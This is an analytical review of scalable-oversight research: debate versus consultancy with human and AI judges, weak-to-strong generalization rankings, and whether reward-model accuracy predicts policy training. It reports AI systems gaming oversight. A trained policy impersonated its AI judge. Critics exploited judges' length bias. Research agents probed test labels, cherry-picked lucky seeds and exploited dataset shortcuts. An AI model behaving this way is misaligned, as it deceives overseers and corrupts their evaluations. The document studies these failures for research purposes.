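*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) found a difference between human and AI judges. The team wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges answered before and after reading.

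In five experiments, 507 people each saw a single debate or consultancy, and about half of them started with a wrong general belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% ($p = 0.028$). Consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

This is better evidence that debate corrects people than that it beats consultancy. Judging from the percentages, 92 people read a debate and 80 used consultancy. Their final scores differ by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6, so the difference could easily be chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so guessing again after reading would have raised its score too. But a larger pool, which includes people who later discussed the debates in groups, was right 61.3% of the time after reading, a score that guessing would rarely produce.

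The results for AI judges with no instructions about what to believe were mixed:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | under 0.01 |

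GPT-5.2's gain is statistically significant and Claude Sonnet 4's loss isn't, but they are about the same size. GPT-5.2 got 11 more verdicts right out of 198, and Claude got 12 fewer right out of 190. Each pair of statements appears in two debates, with the arguments in opposite orders, so the verdicts aren't fully independent. Gemma's drop is the only change in the table large enough to confidently rule out chance as the explanation.

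Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges learned little from the debates because they already knew most of the facts. The human judges knew much less. This would also explain why AI judges did better in the hidden-passage experiments, where they couldn't know the answers in advance.

Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% before reading them to 76.6% after. Its final accuracy didn't differ significantly between consultancy and debate. On these questions, this judge seems to have done best when it read neither.

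### The ranking can depend on what the judge believes

In another version, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a correct or an incorrect general belief about each topic. The overall results for debate and consultancy were similar, at 50.8% and 48%, but this hid a large difference:

| Initial belief | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
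| Correct | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| Incorrect | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

Debate made the judge hold more firmly to its starting belief, whether right or wrong, while consultancy moved it away from that belief. By these figures, debate gives higher accuracy than consultancy only if the judge starts with the correct belief on more than 41% of topics. A ranking from familiar subjects, where judges usually start out right, could therefore reverse on subjects where most judges share a misconception. A prompt gave the judge its beliefs and also told it to change its mind if it heard strong reasons, so judges with real convictions may behave differently.

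A related experiment tested whether reading a debate about one statement helps people judge another statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues take the similarity to the 57.6% from the main experiment as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the 95% interval for the difference between the two results runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, which includes a drop large enough to erase the benefit.

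Combining several people's verdicts after a debate worked better than relying on one. When small groups voted, with confident members' votes counting more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate didn't improve on the members' individual verdicts.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge gets full credit for a correct verdict on all of these scores, however it reached that verdict. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether their judges had checked the answers. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Its macro-F1 barely changed, so the score did not reflect the drop in checking.

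The difference matters if the critic's behaviour changes. Suppose half of all solutions are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. A judge that always sides with the critic is right 85% of the time. If the critic later objects to everything, the same judge is right only half the time, whereas a judge that checks the objections could still do well. This change happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to win debates, as it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

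Panels of AI judges can also reach the right answer just because members conform to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate in Carro and colleagues' study, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Judges in a correct minority switched more often than judges in an incorrect one. Such a panel does well on questions that most of its members already had right, and these questions are probably over-represented among those with known answers.

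The answer key can have the same weakness. Kenton and colleagues marked a mathematical solution correct if its final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was flawed. They told the judge to do the same, so a critic could find a real error without showing that the final answer was wrong. The judge might then have to solve the problem itself, which removes much of the benefit of having a critic. In research, the lab often most wants to know whether the reasoning supports the conclusion, so a critic that finds errors should be more useful there than these experiments suggest.

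### When a model trains against the protocol

Training is a harder test of a protocol than a fixed set of answers. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

Under an ordinary AI judge with no critic, the policy learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Testing this judge on solutions from before training would not have revealed the problem, because the policy hadn't yet learned to write these comments.

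With debate, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under the ordinary judge and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the ordinary judge's, but they consider it more important that the accuracy lasted.

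Debate won only after the team restricted it. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training on debate will by default teach models to exploit the judge. So their result supports a carefully tuned version of debate, and they could tune it because they had an answer key they could use to see when it was failing.

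Another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, but had a less favourable result. The policy's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the policy in that study could solve most of the problems at the start, and that Wells and colleagues had to shorten its reasoning to weaken it. This could explain why the results differ, but nobody has tested it by running both designs on the same problems.

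Reward hacking also developed faster in training when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw one at a time. A lab that picked the comparison method for its accuracy before training could have made a serious mistake.

### Which protocol won where

| Study | Judge | Task | Debaters' advantage over the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | Reading questions | A hidden passage | Debate beat consultancy |
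| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People and AI models | Reading questions | A hidden passage | Debate beat consultancy |
| Kenton's earlier team (2024) | AI models | Mathematics, code, logic, images | Ability | Debate slightly ahead of random consultancy, with no consistent gain over the judge alone |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Grade-school mathematics | Ability, and calculators for some | Debate had the highest ASD |
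| Elasky and colleagues | Five AI models | Code and logic | Ability | Debate won three comparisons and tied two |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Little-known technology | Knowledge | Debate improved answers, with an uncertain lead over consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Little-known technology | Small | Debate and consultancy tied, and both may have done harm |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in training | Competition mathematics | Ability, once trained | Debate beat an ordinary AI judge |

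In the table, debate never clearly loses to random consultancy. It does less well against a judge working alone, which is often the cheaper alternative a lab would consider. The studies also use different scores, so a 14-point lead in macro-F1 in one study and a 2-point lead in final accuracy in another don't show that debate worked better in the first.

One of the weakest results comes from the task closest to what labs need. In a November 2026 research note, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues asked AI judges to tell honest AI safety research code from subtly sabotaged versions. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single judge.

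In another method, Yudelson and colleagues split the work among many agents, each investigating one possible kind of sabotage. This improved on the single judge by about 0.09 in AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A gain of that size would be useful if it were real, but it was within the noise because the test material came from only nine published papers. With nine honest and nine sabotaged projects, for example, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.13. The result justifies running a larger test before choosing this method over the single judge.

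### Do these tests apply to far stronger systems?

Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the modest gap in their experiment would be realistic. But errors can build up even across small steps. If oversight succeeds 90% of the time at each step and failures are independent, it succeeds at five steps in a row only 59% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 77%.

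Debate's performance is hard to extrapolate because Elasky and colleagues' two conditions should change in opposite directions as models improve. A critic's advantage over a fixed judge should grow, which favours debate, but the judge's ability to check the critic's claims should shrink, which works against it. Carro and colleagues think the results so far fit a pattern in which debate works best when the gap between critic and judge is neither very small nor very large, but they didn't vary the gap directly.

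One known danger in debate is the *obfuscated argument*, a long, persuasive case with an error that the honest debater can't locate. Math and coding problems, which have short solutions and definite answers, may rarely produce such arguments. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, considers most debate experiments since then too underpowered to detect this problem.

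Irving discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that he expects "superalignment", the alignment of systems far more intelligent than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, finding the best available protocol may not help much, because even that one could be inadequate. A lab could rank the protocols correctly and still not know whether the best one is safe to rely on.

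Irving is more optimistic, though not because he is confident that today's experiments will carry over. In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he predicted a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded, plans to supplement experiments on frontier models with mathematical models and small-scale experiments that imitate the problems expected above human level. So both men think far more capable systems will differ greatly from current ones, and they disagree mainly about whether people can prepare for that.

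A test whose results don't transfer could do harm. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), a commenter worried that debate would appear to work and then fail catastrophically. Developers who trusted it might take risks they would otherwise avoid, and the resulting harm could outweigh the failures that debate prevents. The objection applies to any oversight method that performs well in tests, but its weight depends on what developers would do without such a method.

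Labs can test part of the transfer assumption by weakening the judge or making the tasks harder while they still have an answer key. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, letting the solver reply to the critic had brought no advantage. With the weakened judge, the version with a reply did best, followed by a single critique and then the ordinary AI judge. The best form of debate therefore changed even under conditions where the team could still check the answers.

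## Do weak-to-strong rankings hold on other tasks and models?

Weak-to-strong rankings often don't hold on other tasks and models. Researchers produce these rankings by comparing how well different training methods help a strong model learn from a weaker model's flawed labels. Some methods have kept their lead on new tasks, but changing the teacher or dataset has reversed many comparisons. One method that recovered 78% of the possible improvement in the lab brought no measurable gain on a commercial model.

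### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small model supervise a large one, to imitate people supervising a future system more capable than themselves. The design resembles sandwiching, but no people take part, so experiments are easy to repeat.

Researchers begin by training the small model, the teacher, on true labels. The teacher then labels new examples, and the large model, the student, trains on those labels, mistakes included. Another copy of the large model trains on true labels, and its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the student could have done. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

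$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much about the task in earlier training, so the labels mainly need to indicate which task to do. The teacher's mistakes may also be hard for it to learn. Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced their teachers' errors less often, even though they were trained to match the teachers' labels.

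Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Training on the teacher's labels alone often recovered more than half of the gap on language tasks for the largest students, but only about 10% in reward modelling.

None of their improvements worked in every setting. A *confidence loss*, which encourages the student to keep its own confident predictions when the teacher disagrees, raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student. *Bootstrapping* uses a chain of models, each of which labels data for a slightly larger one. It clearly helped with chess, helped only a little on language tasks and didn't help in reward modelling.

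Computing PGR requires true labels, both to score the student and to train the ceiling model, so a lab that relies on it has to make the same transfer assumption as with sandwiching.

### PGR when the gap is small

PGR becomes unstable when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling model, because the formula divides by the gap between them:

| Teacher | Ceiling | Student | PGR | PGR if the student scores 1 point higher |
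|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 50% | 70% |
| 79% | 80% | 79.5% | 50% | 150% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance alone could easily produce the changes in the last column.

Published PGRs can be much more extreme than these. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a PGR of −263% for a student that was 4.5 points less accurate than its teacher, because the ceiling was only 1.7 points above the teacher. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one PGR of 1,537.5% and another of −1,315.4%. A student that gained 1.23 points over its teacher would have the first of these PGRs if the ceiling were 0.08 points above the teacher. The paper therefore also reports the student's gain over its teacher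 in points.

This instability doesn't affect the ranking on a single dataset, because every method has the same teacher and ceiling, so PGR only rescales accuracy. But when researchers average PGR over several datasets, those with small gaps between teacher and ceiling can dominate the average. Suppose that on one dataset the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, method A scores 76% and method B scores 70%. On another, the teacher scores 70%, the ceiling is 71%, A scores 69.5% and B scores 70.5%. Method A is 2.5 points more accurate on average, but its average PGR is 15%, compared with 50% for B. Taking the median over many datasets, as Burns and colleagues did for language tasks, makes this less likely.

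PGR also doesn't show whether a lab would do better by training the strong model directly on the true labels it used to train the teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes dividing the error of that directly trained model by the student's error, after subtracting the lowest achievable error from each. Suppose the teacher's error is 20 points, the student's is 10 and the ceiling model's is 0, so PGR is 50%. If the directly trained model's error is 8 points, the ratio is 0.8, and the lab would have done better without the teacher.

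### The same methods with another teacher

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared seven methods on three question-answering datasets. They used GPT-2 as the teacher, then repeated the tests with the more capable Qwen-1.8B. The student was Qwen-14B both times. These are the results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions:

| Method | PGR with GPT-2 as teacher | PGR with Qwen-1.8B as teacher |
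|---|---|---|
| Selective method | 14.92% | 40.67% |
| Reverse KL loss | 5.52% | 33.67% |
| Plain training | 3.92% | 17.56% |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | 3.56% | 40.13% |
| Adaptive confidence loss | −8.32% | 26.11% |
| Confidence loss | −10.76% | 32.85% |
| Product loss | −15.56% | 32.30% |

(The losses are different formulas for how closely the student should follow the teacher's labels.)

With GPT-2 as the teacher, the confidence loss made the student worse than its teacher. With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher, it recovered about a third of the gap and did much better than plain training, which ranked third with GPT-2 but last with Qwen-1.8B. Dividing by a small gap can't explain the difference, because the gap was 25 points with GPT-2 and 11 points with Qwen-1.8B. The result also goes against Burns and colleagues' experiments, where the confidence loss helped most when the teacher was far weaker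 than the student.

The results on all three datasets give a rough pair accuracy for this kind of ranking. Excluding Lang and colleagues' own method, 64% of pairs of methods had the same order under both teachers on the same dataset. When the teacher was the same but the dataset changed, only 49% of pairs kept their order, which is about chance. Some of the methods were less than a tenth of a point apart, so part of this disagreement must be noise. But a lab with results from one dataset would have the same noise in its own ranking.

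Lang and colleagues' selective method kept its top rank in all six comparisons. It trains a classifier to predict whether the student model can already answer a question correctly, and if so, it replaces the teacher's label with the student's answer. But the classifier was trained on true labels from a separate set of science questions, which gave the method information the others didn't have. The classifier also did no better than guessing on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.48 against 0.5 for guessing, so the method's lead may not extend to mathematics.

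How well a method works can also depend on the difference in size between teacher and student. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that its method helped more when the two models were closer in size. Such a method could beat the confidence loss when the gap is small but not when it is large. A lab can choose the gap in an experiment, but it doesn't know how large the gap between its experts and a future model will be.

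### Errors that more labels don't remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that two common approaches can fall short of the ceiling however much data they have. Under their assumptions, neither approach is *consistent*, the statistical term for a method whose error shrinks to zero as the data grow.

One analysis treats a model's answers as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas. The strong model is accurate within each persona but uses the personas in the wrong proportions. The weak teacher's answers have the right proportions but contain mistakes, and training the strong model on those answers passes on some of the mistakes.

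The other approach is *label refinement*, in which the strong model reads some of the teacher's answers and then writes better ones to train on. This lets it infer which persona the lab wants, but not with certainty. Suppose the model initially uses the right persona half the time, and the teacher's examples are nine times as likely under that persona as under the wrong one. The model will then use the right persona for 90% of the refined labels, and producing more labels won't raise that share.

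Somerstep and colleagues also describe a consistent procedure. It separates the personas statistically, then combines the strong model's versions of them in the proportions found in the teacher's answers. They consider it too idealized for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but they tried a simplified version in a small experiment on teaching GPT-4o mini a persona. Training on weak models' answers made the model less accurate. Refinement kept it accurate but didn't fully transfer the persona, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed. The simplified procedure kept the model accurate and transferred the persona.

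This result means that a ranking of these methods, like a ranking of treatment-effect estimators, can change with the amount of data. It doesn't show that either approach is worse in general, because other theorists have proved that training on weak labels can work well under different assumptions.

### Unfamiliar data

Human supervisors will sometimes have to label material unlike anything they learned from. Jeon and colleagues simulated this by training teacher models on ordinary photographs and having them label blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. For more than half of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student trained on those labels did worse than its teacher.

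Unfamiliar data also changed the ranking of methods. Among four methods that use a single teacher, the confidence loss came first on ordinary photographs and bootstrapping came last. But bootstrapping came first on all three datasets that differed from the teacher's training data: wildlife photographs from new locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from another period. Choosing the confidence loss over bootstrapping would have lowered accuracy on these datasets by 0.8, 1.9 and 1.2 points, respectively. Scores varied by about two points between runs, so none of these differences is certain on its own. On the satellite images, even bootstrapping did slightly worse than the teacher.

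Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, which uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. The student starts with the examples on which all the teachers agree. Training then alternates between improving the student and shifting weight towards the teachers whose labels best match the student's predictions. By the end, the best teacher usually had the most weight, although the method never used true labels to compare the teachers. On the three unfamiliar datasets, RAVEN with three teachers averaged 52.0% accuracy, compared with 49.7% when the teachers had equal weights.

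Their explanation for this success depends on the teachers' combined prediction resembling the best teacher's. Like other rankings based on agreement, RAVEN is therefore vulnerable to misconceptions that the teachers share. In the main experiments, the teachers differed only in their random starting points and training settings, so they may not represent human experts well.

On the two datasets where the method sometimes favoured the wrong teacher, it tended to do so when the teachers differed more in accuracy, which is when a wrong choice does the most harm. The teachers' accuracies had an average standard deviation of 8.4 points in those cases, compared with 5.2 points when it favoured the right one.

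Reward models show even larger reversals. Le and colleagues trained them on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness. In one method, the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer before the teacher picks a label. On its training dataset, the student was 15.67 points less accurate than its teacher, but on two other helpfulness datasets it was 9.95 and 6.25 points more accurate. A lab that tested only on the training dataset would have rejected this method. By contrast, the method with the PGR of 1,537.5% produced a student slightly less accurate than its teacher on another dataset.

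Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels makes the student fit the peculiarities of one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, limits how much the student's internal representations can change during training. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but its gains didn't transfer reliably to other datasets either. One student was 0.33 points better than its teacher on the original dataset, 4.69 points better on a second dataset and 2.61 points worse on a third.

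### Nine AI agents search for a better method

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 invent and test weak-to-strong methods. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, the teacher was the much smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They shared their findings and code, and each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress.

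The team then tried two of the agents' leading methods on mathematics and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic's news page about the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code result was about twice the human-tuned one. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the student's predictions before any training, which were much weaker on code.

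A test on a commercial model was less successful. The team applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which chat answers are more helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The news page describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical post, it was a different method with a PGR of 0.78 in the lab. The study reports no production test of the method that reached 0.97.

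The production-tested method works somewhat like Dawid–Skene. It prompts the untrained student for its preferred answer in several ways and estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each item. It combines these preferences and estimates into corrected labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the process with the student's improved predictions. On the production data, the untrained student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences too crudely, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B.

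### Lucky seeds and shortcuts

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time, so they were choosing their methods using the test data. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training. It kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. An agent could also uncover the true labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up.

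Limiting submissions didn't help unless the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

Comparing 0.97 with 0.23 is unfair to the human-tuned methods because the agents made far more attempts, so their best score probably owes more to luck (the winner's curse). Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because the agents' best method also did well on mathematics and code, which they hadn't used to develop it.

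Some methods scored well by exploiting shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. In coding, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. Agents also wrote tests and ran the code against them, which bypassed both the teacher and the student. None of these tricks would help with a research report, which has no tests to run and may have no most common answer.

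Wen and colleagues took the usual precaution of also testing on different data, mostly harder problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data passed those tests too. This may be because the most common answer to a harder problem is also right more often than not. The team kept mathematics and code out of the main search because they were easy to exploit, and Anthropic says it disqualified the entries it caught exploiting such patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing the winners on entirely new ones.

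### What the rankings have predicted

Rankings have carried over best when the differences between methods were large and the new tasks resembled the old ones. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on eight language datasets and smaller models, holding out the full GPT-4 and most of the datasets. Their confidence loss still brought large improvements on most of the 22 datasets. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared two ways of training on a weak model's preferences, using three teacher–student pairs from different model families. The method that gives more weight to the teacher's confident labels did better in seven of nine comparisons.

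The rankings have been much less useful for choosing between methods with similar scores or for predicting how much a method will gain on a new task. They have also failed when a method depended on something the new task lacked. Labs can sometimes detect this before training. For example, measuring how strongly an untrained model prefers one answer to another requires no true labels, and it could have shown a lab that the model's preferences were too weak for the production-tested method to make much use of them.

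All these rankings come from experiments in which small models stood in for people. Burns and colleagues give two reasons this may make the results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than today's students copy a small model's. Today's students have also read many human-written answers to tasks like the ones in the tests. No such text would exist for tasks beyond human ability.

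The second problem could also change the ranking by biasing it towards methods that rely on the student's own predictions, such as the confidence loss. These methods probably benefit most from what the student has already read.

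## Does a reward model's test accuracy predict how well it trains a policy?

A reward model's test accuracy is a good guide to how well it picks the best of several drafts, but a much weaker guide to how well it trains a policy. An accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly, and training can lead the policy to outputs that the reward model scores wrongly and the test didn't cover. The checks that have best predicted training results use outputs from the policy itself.

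### Two proxies in one score

A reward model benchmark is a set of prompts, each with two or more outputs and a label that marks the better one. *Accuracy* is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the labelled order. Write $r$ for the model's score and $r^*$ for the preferences behind the labels. For a prompt $x$ and a pair of outputs $y$ and $y'$ from the benchmark,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\big(\text{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \text{sign}(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))\big)$$

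A lab that chooses a reward model by its test accuracy is using accuracy as a proxy for how well the model will train a policy, and the test labels as a proxy for true preferences. The labels can be wrong. If 80% of them are right, a model that matches 90% of them could be right on anywhere from 70% to 90% of pairs, depending on whether its mismatches fall on right or wrong labels.

Choosing a reward model by its test accuracy treats accuracy on fixed pairs as a proxy for the quality of the trained policy. During training, however, the reward model scores only the policy's outputs, which may be quite different from those in the benchmark. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of standard preference pairs and pairs written by the policy. The model trained without any of the policy's outputs was the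 most accurate of the five on standard pairs (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). When the five models are compared two at a time, the same model is more accurate on both kinds of pairs in only one of the ten comparisons.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

Even perfect accuracy on the policy's own outputs doesn't guarantee good training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the usual training algorithms also use the size of the gaps between them. They make an output more likely the further its score is above the policy's average, so if all the scores are nearly equal, the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*,

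$$E_{y}\left[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\right]$$

where $y$ is an output that the policy writes for prompt $x$, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of such outputs.

Suppose a policy gives each of three answers equally often, and their true qualities are 1, 0.8 and 0. Two reward models use a scale from 0 to 1. The first gives the answers 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, because it keeps its low scores for gibberish that this policy never writes. It orders all three pairs correctly. The second gives 0.6, 0.9 and 0, so it orders one pair wrongly and has an accuracy of 67%, but its reward variance is about 500 times as large. In a simplified form of training, each step multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{0.1 \times \text{score}}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The policy's average true quality changes like this:

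| Training steps | First model (100% accurate) | Second model (67% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

After 50 steps, the policy trained with the less accurate reward model is far ahead. It then settles on the second-best answer, which that reward model wrongly scores highest, and the policy trained with the more accurate one overtakes it after about 350 steps. Developers often stop training early to avoid reward hacking, so the less accurate reward model could well be the better choice.

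Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the bound ten times as large. They also prove that which of two reward models trains better can depend on the policy, because a model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's outputs but nearly equal rewards to another's.

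Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using their five reward models and an artificial sixth. The sixth kept the order of the reference scores but squeezed them closer together, so it was perfectly accurate but had little variance. It trained the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of the two measures had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is probably due largely to the artificial model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship changes with the models compared.

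High variance isn't enough either. Among four public reward models also tested, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own scores the most, but the policy's reference scores didn't improve as much because the reward model was too inaccurate.

Some training algorithms reduce this problem. The widely used GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and divides their scores by the spread within the group. In the example, this would remove most of the first model's disadvantage, but it can't help where the scores contain no signal. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward's higher accuracy only partly translated into a better policy under GRPO, because in some groups neither that reward nor the one it was compared with gave the policy a usable signal.

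### Correlations from a handful of policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of reward model benchmarks, has much more data on using reward models to select answers than on using them for training. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of which test whether a reward model can find the one good answer among four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues scored 113 reward models on it, then had each one pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, including mathematics and coding. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on this second task. If both are roughly normally distributed, the benchmark puts about 84% of pairs of reward models in the right order for selecting answers.

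That is a good result, but picking drafts is close to what the benchmark measures. It doesn't change the policy, and it depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking drafts.

Malik and colleagues trained policies with only 17 of the reward models. The lowest benchmark scores were a rough sign of which reward models would train poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different line of models than the policy. For instance, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct were poor at training Tulu 3, although Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 share a base model. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using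 that reward model itself.

Their training results may also overstate performance, because they report each policy's best checkpoint over a range of settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would still get its best score, but a lab without an answer key couldn't tell which checkpoint had earned it.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. Two, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%) on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. When each trained a copy of the same policy, rewards rose in both runs. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

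To find out why, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the models' reasons with reference reasons. Even when RRM-32B chose the right answer, its reasons failed the check 59.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. It might prefer a sympathetic reply for its bullet points, for example. Their *fidelity score* counts a verdict only if the reasons pass too:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1-\text{share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons})$$

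This gives 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across all the reward models that Lai and colleagues used in training, the policies' average scores on eight tests correlated at 0.366 with accuracy and 0.947 with fidelity.

Each correlation rests on only seven policies, so the difference between them is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity. The collapsed policy also accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. A lab could therefore have used fidelity to spot the problem with RRM-32B, but there is little evidence that fidelity ranks the other six reward models better than accuracy does. In one case, fidelity ranked two of them in the wrong order. Further training on labels alone lowered Qwen3-14B's fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy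 trained with the resulting model scored slightly higher than the one trained with the original (59.4 against 59.1).

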